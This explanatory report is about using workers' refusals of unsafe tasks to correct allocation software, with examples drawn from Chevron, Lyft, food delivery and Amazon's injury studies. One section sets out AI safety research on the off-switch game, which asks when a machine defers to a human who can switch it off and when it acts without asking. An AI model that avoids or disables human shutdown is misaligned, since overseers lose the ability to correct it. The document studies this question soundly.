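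Many industrial companies go beyond the law and give every employee "stop-work authority", the formal power to halt a job they think is unsafe. In August 2012, workers at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, found a leaking pipe, and the refinery kept the unit running while they looked for the source. The pipe ruptured, and a cloud of vapour engulfed 19 employees before the vapour caught fire. All 19 survived, but about 15,000 people from the surrounding area sought medical treatment.

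Chevron's employees had stop-work authority, but the company's own surveys had years earlier shown a reluctance to use it, according to the US Chemical Safety Board's 2015 report on the fire. The board said such programmes fail because workers may think the decision belongs to someone higher up, hesitate to hold up the job, or fear reprisals. Weber, MacGregor and colleagues (2018) put the second reason in the title of their paper on these decisions, *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done*.

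Fear of formal punishment isn't the only thing that keeps workers from speaking up. In *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 employees, mostly in office jobs, and 85% recalled at least one important concern they had felt unable to raise with a boss. The most common reason was fear of being seen as a troublemaker or complainer. Removing refusals from the acceptance rate wouldn't do much to reduce that fear.

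People also look to others to judge whether something is dangerous. In an experiment by Latané and Darley (1968), students filled in a questionnaire while smoke came into the room through a vent. Of those who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, but only 10% did when two other people in the room, secretly working for the researchers, ignored it. The students had no job to lose, so fear of dismissal can't explain their silence. An app could similarly discourage couriers from reporting a danger by showing that 12 others have already delivered to the address today.

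Workers stop more readily when stopping is a small step. Mishina's 1992 case study of a Toyota plant in Kentucky describes a cord that assembly workers pull when they notice a problem. The cord calls a team leader, and the line stops only if the two of them can't fix the problem before the car reaches the end of the work station. Workers pulled it nearly a dozen times per shift on average, and typically one of those pulls stopped the line. Most pulls probably concerned defects or delays, so the figures don't show how workers would behave when facing real danger. But workers there don't have to be sure that stopping the line is justified before they pull the cord, because at first it only calls the team leader to look at the problem.

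An allocation system could offer the same thing through a "check this first" button. Pressing it would pause the task, keep paying the worker and send the question to the person on duty. A picker who isn't sure about a leaning pallet could press it without refusing the task. If nobody answered within a few minutes, the software would automatically put the task on hold, so the worker wouldn't have to stop the job themselves.

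## Changing the allocation system after refusals

Putting a refused task on hold protects the next worker, but unless someone changes the software, it will probably issue the same instruction again. The change may mean correcting a single number or training a new model. Small changes are usually worth trying first because their side effects are easier to predict.

### Five kinds of correction

| Correction | Example | When it is right | Who should approve it |
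| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fix the data | Change a parcel's listed weight from 8 kg to 28 kg | Someone has checked the record and found it wrong | The supervisor on duty |
| Add a hard limit | No one-person lifts above 25 kg | Breaking the limit could injure someone, however much time it saves | The safety officer, with workers' representatives |
| Change a time estimate | Allow nine minutes for a building instead of four | The task is safe at a normal pace but not at the planned one | The planner and whoever sets pay and targets |
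| Change the objective | Count stairs and carrying as costs, along with minutes | Workers keep objecting to assignments that break no rule | Senior management, with safety staff and workers' representatives |
| Retrain a model | Predict which parcels have the wrong weight on file | The pattern is too complicated for a rule, and inspections have shown what was wrong | Engineers and the safety officer, after a staged test |

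Supervisors need to be able to correct a map, a weight or an access code without anyone else's approval, since another worker may be about to rely on it. The correction has to reach the original record, or the next depot will get the old weight. Entries about temporary conditions, such as icy steps, also need an expiry date so that the software doesn't keep avoiding the steps after the ice has melted.

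A hard limit removes an assignment from the options before the software compares them, while a penalty only lowers the assignment's score. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for the Meal Delivery Problem* (2021) describes a dispatch model with soft constraints, which it loses points for breaking but may still break, and names this as a limitation where strict limits exist. If software of this kind loses 10 points for an overweight lift and gains 12 for getting a truck out on time, it will assign the lift. If no permitted option remains under a hard limit, the software should leave the task undone and call a supervisor.

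Anyone on duty should be able to add a temporary limit, but only the safety officer should be able to remove one. A needless limit wastes time until someone notices it, but removing a necessary one may injure somebody before anyone notices the mistake.

A longer time estimate helps a driver who has been running up the stairs to keep to the schedule, but not one who has a broken lift and a parcel too heavy to carry up six floors at any speed. Planners should also check what else uses the estimate. If pay or performance targets depend on it, a correction meant to slow people down could cut their earnings.

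Changing the objective affects every assignment. *A Bi-Objective Approach to Last-Mile Delivery Routing Considering Driver Preferences* (2024) compares three versions of a delivery route: the fastest at 172 minutes, Amazon's own plan at 177, and a compromise close to Amazon's at 174.5. The paper notes that drivers or planners may justify the extra minutes because a route is safer or easier. Suppose the fastest route makes the driver cross a busy road on foot and Amazon's doesn't. If the planner adds a six-minute penalty to any route with such a crossing, the fastest route counts as 178 minutes and Amazon's becomes the better of the two. The size of the penalty is a judgement about safety, so an engineer shouldn't set it alone.

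Retraining comes last because it is the hardest change to check. Researchers who used the Amazon routes mentioned earlier mostly tried to imitate drivers. *Learning from Drivers to Tackle the Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (2022) gives a good reason for this: planners optimise cost, time or distance, which don't capture all the problems drivers meet. *Constrained Local Search for Last-Mile Routing* (2021) imitates drivers by adding constraints, such as the order of zones, which people can at least read and question. But imitation also copies drivers' mistakes. *Preference-Aware Delivery Planning for Last-Mile Logistics* (2023) points out that drivers' changes can use more fuel and time and disrupt the order in which others packed the van.

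### Predicting refusals instead of fixing tasks

Software trained on refusals can reduce them by learning which workers refuse or by learning what was wrong with the task, but only the second makes the work safer.

In the earlier example without a penalty, workers refused 12 of 20 dangerous tasks and carried out 8. Half of the workers were short of money and refused 30% of dangerous tasks, while the other half refused 90%. Suppose one operator's software learns to send these tasks to the workers who are short of money, while another operator investigates the refusals and makes 10 of the 20 tasks safe.

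| | Before | Send the tasks to workers who rarely refuse | Make 10 of the tasks safe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All refusals, out of 1,000 tasks | 61 | about 55 | about 55 |
| Dangerous tasks refused | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Dangerous tasks carried out | 8 | 14 | 4 |

The first operator has nearly doubled the number of dangerous tasks that people carry out, but its refusal figures are the same as the second operator's. The software can produce this result without any data on danger if it learns that some workers accept tasks that others refuse.

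Dispatch research mostly takes the first approach, because it treats a refusal as a delay. Ekbatani, Niazadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Exclusive Notifications for Ride-Hailing at Lyft II*, describe how Lyft scores each possible match between a rider and a driver. The factors they name include the predicted pick-up time, the length of the trip, the pay and how busy the driver is. Their model then gives each driver a probability of accepting. If the platform asks one driver, the expected score is

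expected score = probability of accepting × match score

Suppose the software ranks drivers by multiplying match score by acceptance rate. A driver with a match score of 10 who accepts 30% of the time gets 3, and one with a score of 8 who accepts 90% of the time gets 7.2, so the software offers the job to the second driver. If the first driver usually refuses because the road floods, this method sends someone else down the same road instead of avoiding the flood.

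Most of the research is about sending a request to several drivers at once. In simulations based on Lyft's data, this shortened waits and increased the number of completed matches. But if the road is flooded, asking five drivers at once is like re-offering the request five times in a row, except that someone probably accepts within seconds. Nobody has time to read a hazard report before that driver sets off. If the app then withdraws the request from the other drivers, the log won't include refusals from those who were about to decline.

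The companion paper, *Non-Exclusive Notifications for Ride-Hailing at Lyft I* (2026), lists fatigue, destination preferences and traffic among the reasons for refusing, and models refusals as random and independent between drivers. This simplification is reasonable for studying delays but not hazards, because a flood gives every driver the same reason to refuse.

Both papers also consider using one average acceptance probability for all drivers. This stops the software from steering particular rides to drivers who seldom refuse, as long as the match score doesn't include refusals either. It needn't make the computation harder, since the first paper shows how to find the exact optimum efficiently when acceptance doesn't depend on the driver and the platform waits to pick the best match among those who accept.

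Other models predict acceptance from the job's features. In *What is the Long-Term Value of Reliability?* (2026), simulated couriers are more likely to accept an order with a bigger tip and less likely to accept a distant one. Severe weather appears in the simulation as a cause of swings in demand. *Pricing, bundling, and driver behavior in crowdsourced delivery* uses the detour, the number of orders and the pay. Such models typically use a logistic formula:

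P(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × pay − c × effort))

Adding a hazard to this formula wouldn't solve the problem by itself. Suppose each extra dollar raises the sum in the exponent by 0.5 and an icy staircase lowers it by 1.5. Three extra dollars then bring acceptance back to normal, so software that uses the formula to set pay will raise pay by three dollars without getting the ice removed.

*Discriminatory Order Assignment and Payment Setting on Food-Delivery Platforms* shows how this kind of sorting can arise without anyone planning it. Zhao and Li trained dispatch software to maximise profit, using food-delivery data from Hong Kong and each courier's history of accepting and rejecting orders. Couriers differed in their reservation value, roughly the pay below which they turn work down. At peak times the software gave the longest trips to couriers with low reservation values, because long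 orders were the most valuable and these couriers were the least likely to reject them. Selective couriers got more orders and more pay per minute, but their trips were so short that they earned less per hour.

Zhao and Li studied distance rather than danger, and they used their own software, not a platform's. But the incentive would be the same for a valuable order that had to be delivered up an icy hill. That incentive is a practical reason to keep workers' refusal histories out of assignment decisions, as recommended earlier.

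Prediction is useful when it leads someone to change the task. Alibaba's researchers predicted which boxes packers would reject and changed the instruction for everyone. *Predicting Drivers' Route Trajectories in Last-Mile Delivery* (2023) suggests comparing predicted routes with planned ones to infer why drivers deviate, then adjusting the company's planning "and/or driver incentives". Whether the company changes the planning or the incentives matters a great deal if drivers are avoiding a dangerous junction. The paper leaves the causes of the deviations to future research, so a planner would still have to ask the drivers.

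### Which instructions to leave open to refusal

An operator can also use predictions to decide when a person should have a say. Imdahl (2023), in *Human-AI Interaction in Supply Chain Decision-Making*, presents a system that does this for planners who review orders recommended by software. The system automated more than 70% of the orders, choosing those that a planner was unlikely to improve. Planners adjusted 5.9% of the rest, and 47% of those adjustments were improvements.

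The decision depends on the value of a good adjustment (v), the cost of a bad one (s) and the cost of the planner's time (c). If q is the chance that the person's change would be an improvement, leaving the decision open is worthwhile when

q > (s + c) / (v + s)

Suppose a good adjustment saves 14 minutes, a bad one wastes 10, and reviewing takes 2. The threshold is 12/24, or 50%, so it makes sense to automate a lot. If a good adjustment prevents an injury that would lose 200 working hours, the threshold falls to 12/12,010, or about 0.1%, close to the 1 in 1,200 found earlier for refused lifts. Workers should therefore still be able to refuse nearly every instruction to lift, climb or drive.

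### Why completed tasks look too safe

An operator might train a model on injuries to predict danger directly. This approach again has the selective labels problem, because workers aren't injured by tasks they refuse.

Suppose a warehouse assigns 100 heavy lifts. Workers refuse 40 of them, which would have injured 5% of the people doing them. They complete the other 60, which injure 1%. A model trained on completed lifts estimates a risk of 1%, but the true risk of the lifts the software assigned is

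0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 5% = 2.6%

More data of the same kind doesn't help. After 100,000 assigned lifts, the model would have data on 60,000 completed lifts with about 600 injuries, and it would estimate the injury rate very precisely at 1%. If the operator concluded that workers were overcautious and stopped them from refusing, injuries would rise from 0.6 to 2.6 per 100 assigned lifts.

The missing data affect some decisions more than others. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls working with a lender whose staff approved or denied small loans. The records showed whether borrowers had repaid loans that the staff approved but the software would have denied. There were no repayment records for loans that the software would have approved but the staff denied, because those loans were never made.

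The same applies to weight limits. An operator who wants to ban one-person lifts above 25 kg can look up what happened when people did them, but after workers have refused such lifts for years, an operator who wants to raise the limit to 35 kg has almost no evidence that it would be safe.

### How to fill in the missing outcomes

The most direct remedy is to inspect refused tasks. Weighing the 40 parcels shows how many were over the limit, which is often enough to decide what to fix, though it doesn't reveal the injury rate. *Hidden Tails* (2026), a paper on estimating the worst losses when outcomes are missing, offers a way to choose when there isn't time to inspect everything. It ranks cases by how much uncertainty an observation would remove relative to the time and resources it takes. Weighing a parcel takes five minutes and visiting a staircase may take an hour, so the visit would have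 to remove twelve times as much uncertainty to rank as high. The operator should also pick some inspections at random, since otherwise nobody will learn how common hazards are among tasks that seemed harmless.

Another remedy is weighting, in which completed tasks stand in for similar refused ones. Suppose 50 of the 100 lifts were on a wet floor, with a 5% risk of injury, and workers refused 40 of these. The other 50 were on a dry floor, with a risk of 0.2%, and workers completed all of them. Each of the 10 completed wet lifts then counts five times, so that together they represent all 50:

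(10 × 5 × 5% + 50 × 0.2%) / 100 = 2.6%

The method gets the right answer here because the software has a record of which floors were wet. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) states the two conditions for this kind of estimate. Among tasks that look alike in the data, refusing must be unrelated to the outcome, and every kind of task must have some chance of being completed. The first condition fails if workers refuse lifts where there is unrecorded oil on the floor. The second fails if workers refuse all wet lifts, because there are then no completed wet lifts to weight.

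Even when both conditions hold, an estimate based on only a few lifts can be misleading. If each wet lift carries a 5% risk of injury, there is a 60% chance that ten wet lifts injure nobody. In that case, the weighted estimate would be even lower than the unweighted one.

When the data doesn't include the reasons for refusing, the operator can still work out bounds on the risk. If nothing is known about the 40 refused lifts, anywhere from none to all of them might have caused an injury, so the true risk is between 0.6% and 40.6%. That range is too wide to be much use. If the safety officer is confident that no lift in the building has more than a 10% chance of injuring someone, and that refused lifts are at least as risky as completed ones, the range narrows to between 1% and 4.6%. The true figure is still unknown, but 1% is the most optimistic estimate consistent with the evidence.

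An operator can learn more by comparing two versions of the system while leaving workers free to refuse under both. D'Amour explains why this works in a commentary on research by Ben-Michael and colleagues. For example, a warehouse could randomly divide 20,000 lifts between the current app and one that displays the weight of each load.

| | Current app | App that displays the weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
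| Lifts assigned | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Lifts refused | 600 | 800 |
| Injuries | 40 | 25 |

Because the split was random, both groups contained about the same number of lifts that would have injured someone. Workers with the new app therefore refused about 15 more of these lifts, along with about 185 more harmless ones. The operator still doesn't know how many injuries the refusals prevented in total, but can decide whether preventing 15 more injuries justifies refusing 185 more harmless lifts.

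The comparison assumes that displaying the weight affects only whether workers do the lift. If seeing "28 kg" also makes them bend their knees, some of the 15 injuries disappeared because of better technique. The display would still be useful, but the comparison would be weaker evidence about refusals. The comparison also assumes that one decision doesn't affect other tasks, so the warehouse can't re-offer a refused lift to somebody in the other group.

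Making people do a random sample of refused lifts is unacceptable when the lifts may be hazardous, although it would be the simplest remedy statistically. A lender can do something similar by approving a few doubtful loans and accepting the losses, but here people would be hurt. To estimate a 5% injury risk to within two percentage points, the operator would need about 450 refused lifts and would injure about 23 people, each told to do something a colleague thought was dangerous. The operator can instead choose at random which refused tasks to inspect, or test a suspect steel plate with a loaded trolley while nobody is on the plate.

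### The off-switch game

Using a refusal to correct the software means treating the refusal as information about what the software's goal should be. AI safety researchers have studied the similar problem of when a machine should let a person stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this with a robot and a human. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

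Acting has a value U for the human, which may be negative, and switching off has a value of zero. The human knows U and the robot doesn't. The robot's goal is to maximise value for the human. If π(U) is the probability that the human allows the action, the benefit of waiting is

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

where E means the average over the robot's uncertainty about U. A perfectly rational human allows the action exactly when U is positive. Δ can't then be negative, and it is above zero whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. Being switched off costs such a robot nothing, since it happens only when acting would have done harm.

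To apply the formula to the 1,000 tasks in the earlier example, suppose each of the 980 safe tasks is worth 5 minutes and each of the 20 dangerous ones loses an average of 60 minutes to injuries. Issuing instructions that nobody can refuse is then worth 980 × 5 − 20 × 60 = 3,700 minutes. The table shows the benefit of letting different workers refuse.

| Worker | Refuses dangerous tasks | Refuses safe tasks | Value in minutes | Benefit of waiting (Δ) |
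| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always right | 100% | 0% | 4,900 | +1,200 |
| No penalty for refusing | 60% | 5% | 4,175 | +475 |
| Afraid of a penalty | 15% | 1% | 3,831 | +131 |
| Too tired to tell the difference | 5% | 5% | 3,515 | −185 |
| Underpaid | 60% | 30% | 2,950 | −750 |

The software should not ignore the underpaid workers, even though this measure implies that it should. They catch as many dangers as the workers in the second row, and the operator can reduce their 294 refusals of safe tasks, which are about pay, by paying more or asking for a reason. The frightened workers' refusals are worth less than a third as much as those of workers who face no penalty, and the operator could recover the difference by dropping the penalty.

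An allocation system also can't act at once as the robot can, because somebody has to pick up the box. But it can penalize refusals, remove the decline button or keep re-offering the task. These have roughly the same effect as disabling the off switch in the game.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot has reason to wait for a person who might make a mistake only if it is uncertain of U. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) reports 1,000 simulations in which a robot learned a person's preferences from 30 noisy choices. Versions of the robot that kept only a single best estimate never deferred to the person, while those that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did. Allocation software has the same defect if it stores its estimate for a building as "four minutes", with no range.

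The game also assumes that the human has all the relevant facts. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and finds that it may be best for the machine to act without asking, even when the human is perfectly rational. In the paper's example, only the human knows which operating system a computer runs, and only the machine knows which system a piece of code suits. Always asking earns an average of 1 point, while asking only about the code that could crash the computer earns 1.75.

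In physical work, the worker and the software often know different things. A courier can see the ice, while the software may have a report that the bridge on the other route has closed. Garber and colleagues prove that if one side can pass on all its observations, the other can safely decide alone. A refusal with a stated reason comes closer to that than a tap on "decline". But they also show that partly improving either side's information can make the machine defer less, so adding sensors to a warehouse doesn't automatically make its software more responsive to refusals.

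### Refusals as reward-rational choices

The off-switch game shows when to listen but says little about how to learn from what a person does. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, offer a general method. It treats any human reaction as a choice from a set of options, C. Each option c leads to some behaviour, ψ(c), and r measures how good that behaviour is. The probability of choosing c is

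P(c | r, C) = e^(β × r(ψ(c))) / Σ e^(β × r(ψ(c′)))

where the sum runs over all the options, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better one. The software then uses Bayes' rule to update its belief about r.

Suppose a courier turns back at some steps, where stopping is worth 0. Completing the delivery is worth +1 if the software's objective is right and −3 if it has missed a danger. The software initially assigns a 2% probability to having missed a danger. The refusal raises this to about 7% if β, the assumed reliability of couriers, is 1, and to about 30% if β is 3. Because the result depends heavily on β, the designer should estimate it from refusals that someone has inspected.

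The software also has to allow for relevant factors missing from its list. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, find that a robot missing relevant features obeys less than it should, while one with irrelevant extra features errs towards obeying. They propose that the robot follow its first several orders regardless and check how often its own model could have made sense of them. If the model often couldn't, the robot probably lacks a feature and should keep obeying.

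An engineer can check whether any weighting of distance, weight and pay would explain a refusal. If a courier turns down a short, light, well-paid order, none would. Some other factor must be involved, so a person should ask the courier about it before anyone retrains the model.

### When the worker is tired, underpaid or afraid

The standard version of the formula treats mistakes as random noise of a fixed size. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) criticises this and proposes varying β so that the software gives less weight to choices likely to reflect a bias. Lowering β near the end of a long shift could be a mistake, however. A tired worker may judge loads less reliably, but a lift that was safe at 8 am may also be dangerous for the same person after ten hours. The software would then discount refusals when the risk is highest. It is better to include the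 hours worked in the task description.

In the off-switch game, the robot works for the human and shares their goal. An allocation system works for the operator, whose goal differs from an underpaid worker's. Benavoli and colleagues prove that the human has no reason to lie in their version of the game, but the proof depends on the robot maximising the human's payoff. If a platform raises the fee after each refusal, a courier can gain by calling a safe staircase icy. Even an honest refusal can be about both danger and pay, as with the $4 order to the icy steps.

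Fear undermines the assumption that giving feedback has no downside for the person who gives it. Garber and colleagues note that the main results of the original off-switch game require this assumption. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that someone who values the off switch shouldn't penalise messages to the robot.

The other assumption is that the software has the right list of the options the person chose from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts because she never noticed the cheap ones. A robot that is programmed to assume she saw both will infer that she prefers to pay more. In the paper's simulations, such errors usually made no difference to what the robot did, but in the worst cases it inferred the opposite of the truth.

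The same problem arises when a penalty keeps a worker from refusing. Suppose the software gives a lift a 50% chance of being dangerous. The values are the same as for the courier and β is 1, but a penalty takes 4 points off the value of refusing. The worker accepts. If the software ignores the penalty, it lowers the chance of danger to 6%. If it includes the penalty, it lowers the chance only to 42%, because most workers in her position would have accepted a dangerous lift too.

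### What a fall in refusals can mean

After a change, refusals may fall because the tasks are better, because workers have become less willing to refuse, or because different people are doing the work. The third is easy to miss. Suppose 20 of 100 workers refuse 15% of their tasks and the other 80 refuse 2.5%, for an average of 5%. If 10 of the 20 leave and their replacements refuse 2.5%, the average falls by a quarter, to 3.75%, even though no task has changed and nobody has changed their behaviour.

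The software can also change how people respond to it. Ekbatani and colleagues assume that drivers accept requests as readily under the new dispatch method as under the old one, and leave changes in behaviour to future research. But when the first driver to accept gets the ride, drivers have a reason to accept before reading the request. Acceptance would rise, and the platform might conclude that the requests had improved. If it then retrained its model on the new data, the model would predict few refusals, and the platform would have even less reason to look for hazards.

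An operator can distinguish between the explanations by collecting evidence that doesn't depend on refusals. Inspectors can check randomly chosen tasks, including accepted ones. The operator can also plant harmless errors, such as an instruction to fetch an item from a shelf that doesn't exist, and count how many workers report them. The operator should tell workers in advance that it runs such tests and that it won't score individual workers on them.

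| If refusals fell because | Inspectors find | Workers report planted errors | Refusals by people who were there before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The tasks are better | Fewer hazards | As often as before | Fall |
| Workers are quieter | As many hazards | Less often | Fall |
| The workforce is different | As many hazards | More or less often, depending on who joined | Stay about the same |

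If two of these happen at once, the table only shows which questions to ask next. Injury records can add evidence, but they take longer to accumulate.

### A staged rollout

The operator should make urgent repairs, such as securing a loose plate or correcting a listed weight, everywhere at once without waiting for a trial. Staged rollouts are for changes whose side effects nobody can foresee, such as a new objective or a retrained model.

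The first step is to run the new version on past tasks and list the instructions that would have changed. The records contain no injuries from tasks that workers refused, so they can support a stricter rule but not a looser one. Someone should therefore read every case where the new version would again assign a task that a worker refused for safety.

Next, the new version runs alongside the old one for a few weeks without giving workers instructions. Supervisors and experienced workers look at a sample of the cases where the two versions' assignments differ. They may notice, for example, that the new version saves four minutes by sending pickers through a forklift lane.

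The third stage is a trial at a few sites, which use the new version on randomly chosen shifts. Randomising by shift is usually better than randomising by worker, because a task that one worker refuses often goes to a colleague, who may be using the other version. Workers must be free to refuse on every shift, and the operator should leave pay, penalties and the decline button unchanged during the trial. If a new bonus for accepting tasks starts in the same week, the operator cannot tell whether the software or the bonus reduced refusals.

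The trial needs enough inspections to show a difference. If 2% of tasks are hazardous and the change halves that, reliably detecting the improvement takes about 2,300 random inspections under each version. Among the kinds of task that workers often refuse, perhaps 20% are hazardous, and about 200 inspections under each version would be enough to detect a halving. Inspectors should choose these tasks by type, place or load before anyone accepts or refuses them, and shouldn't know which version assigned them.

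The operator can then add sites a few at a time and keep the old version ready. Before the operator expands the rollout, the safety officer and workers' representatives should agree on what would stop it. Good reasons to stop include one confirmed serious hazard that the old version would have avoided, or a clear drop in reports of planted errors. A fall in refusals alone shouldn't be enough reason to continue.

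## Checking refusals against injury and incident records

Inspections and planted errors show whether instructions have improved, but the main reason to act on refusals is to prevent injuries. An operator therefore also needs to know whether fewer people get hurt, and whether injuries happen on the kinds of task that workers refuse. Most employers already keep injury records, but these records leave out many injuries and seldom include the software's instructions to the worker.

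### What each record leaves out

US employers must record certain work-related injuries and illnesses in the federal safety agency's OSHA 300 log. An injury generally must be recorded if it needs more than first aid. The national injury survey relies on these logs, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026).

Claims Journal's *Employer-Reported Workplace Injuries, Illnesses Fell to Lowest Level Since 2003* (2026) gives the latest results. Private employers reported 2.4 million cases for 2025, or 2.3 per 100 full-time workers. In warehousing and storage the rate was 4.5, about twice as high, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. To allow for part-time work and overtime, statisticians calculate the rate from hours:

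rate = cases × 200,000 / hours worked

The 200,000 is the number of hours 100 people work in a year at 40 hours a week for 50 weeks. A warehouse with 15 cases in a million hours has a rate of 3.

Totals can change for reasons other than danger. Cases among couriers and messengers rose by 7,700 in 2025, to 75,200. The Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes this to an increase of 9,500 in cases where employers transferred injured people to other jobs or restricted their duties, so all other cases together must have fallen by about 1,800. Perhaps more couriers got hurt, but employers may also have given injured people lighter work more often instead of sending them home.

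| Record | What it includes | What it tends to miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Employer's injury log | Injuries that needed more than first aid | Minor injuries, injuries that workers hid, anyone who isn't an employee |
| Compensation claims | Injuries for which a worker claimed treatment or lost wages | Workers who didn't claim or weren't eligible |
| Hospital records | Serious injuries, whoever the employer is | Whether the patient was working, unless someone asked |
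| Police crash reports | Collisions on public roads | Falls on stairs, assaults, strained backs |
| Near-miss reports | Events that could have injured someone but didn't | Whatever people don't notice or are afraid to report |
| Worker surveys | Injuries that nobody reported, including those of the self-employed | People who died or gave up the work after an injury |

An injury log may show that a picker strained her back lifting a box in aisle 12, but it probably won't show that the software listed the box at 8 kg or that a colleague had refused to lift it an hour earlier. The operator can easily fix this by adding the task number to every injury report.

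The injury may also be in another company's log. Employers normally record only their own staff's injuries, and the driver in the Illinois tornado worked for a separate delivery company. If an operator hands a dangerous district to outside carriers, its own injury rate will fall even if just as many people get hurt there.

### Why couriers are missing from the figures

A self-employed courier has no employer to keep an injury log. *Do you speed when you dash?* (Hagan-Haynes, Brooks-Russell and colleagues, 2026) reports that such couriers are also rarely eligible for workers' compensation and that the federal safety agency has no authority over them. The 75,200 cases among couriers and messengers therefore leave out most people who deliver meals through apps.

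Hospitals treat these couriers but may not know they were working. In the Australian state of Victoria, one in 20 people who went to hospital after an e-bike accident said they had been at work, according to The Conversation's *Apps pressure delivery riders into courting danger*. In New South Wales, serious injuries involving food-delivery riders rose from 2 in 2017 to 75 in 2020. The number of riders probably grew a lot over that period, so the increase doesn't show how much riskier each delivery became.

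Platforms could keep their own incident records, but couriers don't always tell them what happened. Hagan-Haynes and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Figueroa and colleagues of 500 New York couriers, nearly half of whom had been in a collision. Couriers there often didn't report incidents because they feared a penalty for not completing the delivery.

The most detailed figures on app couriers come from a survey by New York City's consumer and worker protection department. In June and July 2022, the department used contact details from the platforms to invite an estimated 122,539 people who had recently delivered restaurant meals. *A Price Too High* (Laskaris, Hussein and colleagues, 2024) analysed the answers of 1,650 of them. Of these, 21.9% reported an injury at work that resulted from an assault or made them miss work, lose consciousness or get medical care, and 20.8% reported being assaulted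 on the job.

These rates cover couriers' whole time in the work, not a single year. The analysis also excluded people who had stopped delivering, some of whom may have stopped because of an injury. The department divided respondents at random among three questionnaires, and 2,150 completed the one on safety, so probably about one in 20 of those invited took part. People with an injury to report may have been more willing to answer.

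Among couriers for whom delivery was the main or only job, 27.6% had been injured, compared with 10.3% of those who did it on the side. The table shows how this gap shrinks as Laskaris and colleagues adjust for other differences.

| Adjusted for | Injuries among main-job couriers, relative to the rest |
| --- | --- |
| Age, gender, ethnicity, English and time in the job | 2.39 times |
| The same, plus type of vehicle | 2.02 times |
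| The same, plus weekly hours | 1.61 times |

Longer hours and more riding on e-bikes and mopeds account for over half of the excess, but the remaining gap is too large to attribute to chance (95% confidence interval 1.20 to 2.16). Couriers who depend on the income may ride faster or turn down fewer dangerous jobs. They may also work longer hours than other couriers in the same band, since the survey recorded hours only in three broad bands. The result fits the earlier assumption that workers short of money accept more danger, but doesn't test it, because nobody asked these couriers what they had refused.

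### Amazon's internal studies of speed and injuries

Much of the public evidence on pace and injuries in warehouses comes from the Senate HELP Committee's *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024). Senator Bernie Sanders chaired the committee, and its majority staff wrote the report after interviewing 135 workers. The workers volunteered their stories, so they aren't a representative sample. Amazon supplied 285 documents, and the staff repeatedly complain about what was missing.

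The staff calculate that Amazon's warehouses recorded over 30% more injuries than the industry average in 2023, and that its workers were nearly twice as likely to get hurt as those at other companies' warehouses. The first figure is lower because the industry average includes Amazon, which is large enough to raise it. The comparison doesn't show what caused the difference, since the companies may differ in the work they do and in how carefully they record injuries.

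Amazon's own research comes closer to the cause. In early 2020 its injury rate fell 40% below the previous year's level, and the company started a study called Project Soteria to find out why. Researchers examined 42 factors that could affect injuries, using more than 4 million data points on about 423,000 employees over 28 weeks.

One of those factors was discipline for working too slowly. Amazon normally sent automatic warnings to the slowest 5% of workers in certain jobs, but paused this in March 2020. The researchers concluded that the pause helped reduce injuries. At some sites, a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first warning for slowness, and the researchers thought stress and fear of dismissal might be the cause. They also estimated that 15 extra hours of flexible time off reduced the likelihood of a reported injury by 15%.

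This comes closest to testing what happens when an employer removes a penalty, although the penalty was for working slowly, not for refusing work. Slowness and refusal overlap in practice, since workers who stop because of a hazard also fall behind.

The evidence has several weaknesses. Amazon stopped monitoring work rates and introduced unlimited unpaid time off in the same month, during a pandemic that changed much else. More time off may have let people with sore backs stay at home without reporting an injury. A worker who is already in pain may also slow down, get a warning and only then report the injury, in which case the warning would come before the report but would not have caused the injury.

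Soteria's researchers recommended keeping the pause, but Amazon's leadership refused and asked for proposals that wouldn't reduce productivity. When Amazon resumed warnings in October 2020, it gave them to the slowest 3% of workers, and it later returned to 5%.

In 2022 Amazon had another internal team, Core AI, review Soteria's work. Core AI disputed that speed caused injuries. It found that workers who averaged 250 units an hour had nearly half the injury rate of those who averaged 100. It suggested that some workers were both slower and more prone to injury, which it called "frailty". Amazon told the committee that the review had exposed flaws in Soteria's methods, and one of the reviewers testified that he disagreed with Soteria's conclusion about the pause.

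Core AI's result has the same problem in reverse. The team couldn't follow individuals over time, so a picker who slowed down because of an injured shoulder would make slow work look dangerous. It also had data on how fast people worked but not on how fast Amazon expected them to work. Even if fast workers were safer than slow ones at every site, higher targets could still cause more injuries. Committee staff didn't have the data to check either team's analysis.

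Another study, Project Elderwand, looked at back injuries among people picking items in robotic warehouses. It proposed a maximum of 1,940 picks in a ten-hour shift, compared with an average of 2,398. Software would stop assigning work to people who were going too fast and tell them to take a break. Elderwand estimated that the limit would lower the risk of musculoskeletal disorders (damage to muscles, joints and tendons) by 19.1%.

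That estimate looks unreliable. The limit would cut the average number of picks by exactly 19.1%, so the researchers probably assumed that risk falls in proportion to picks. But they also reported that each additional 100 items raised injury risk by only 0.7–0.9%. On that basis, 458 fewer picks would reduce the risk by about 3–4%. Amazon tested how the software affected operations, but the trial was too small to measure injuries. Amazon did not adopt the limit and said the tool couldn't enforce it.

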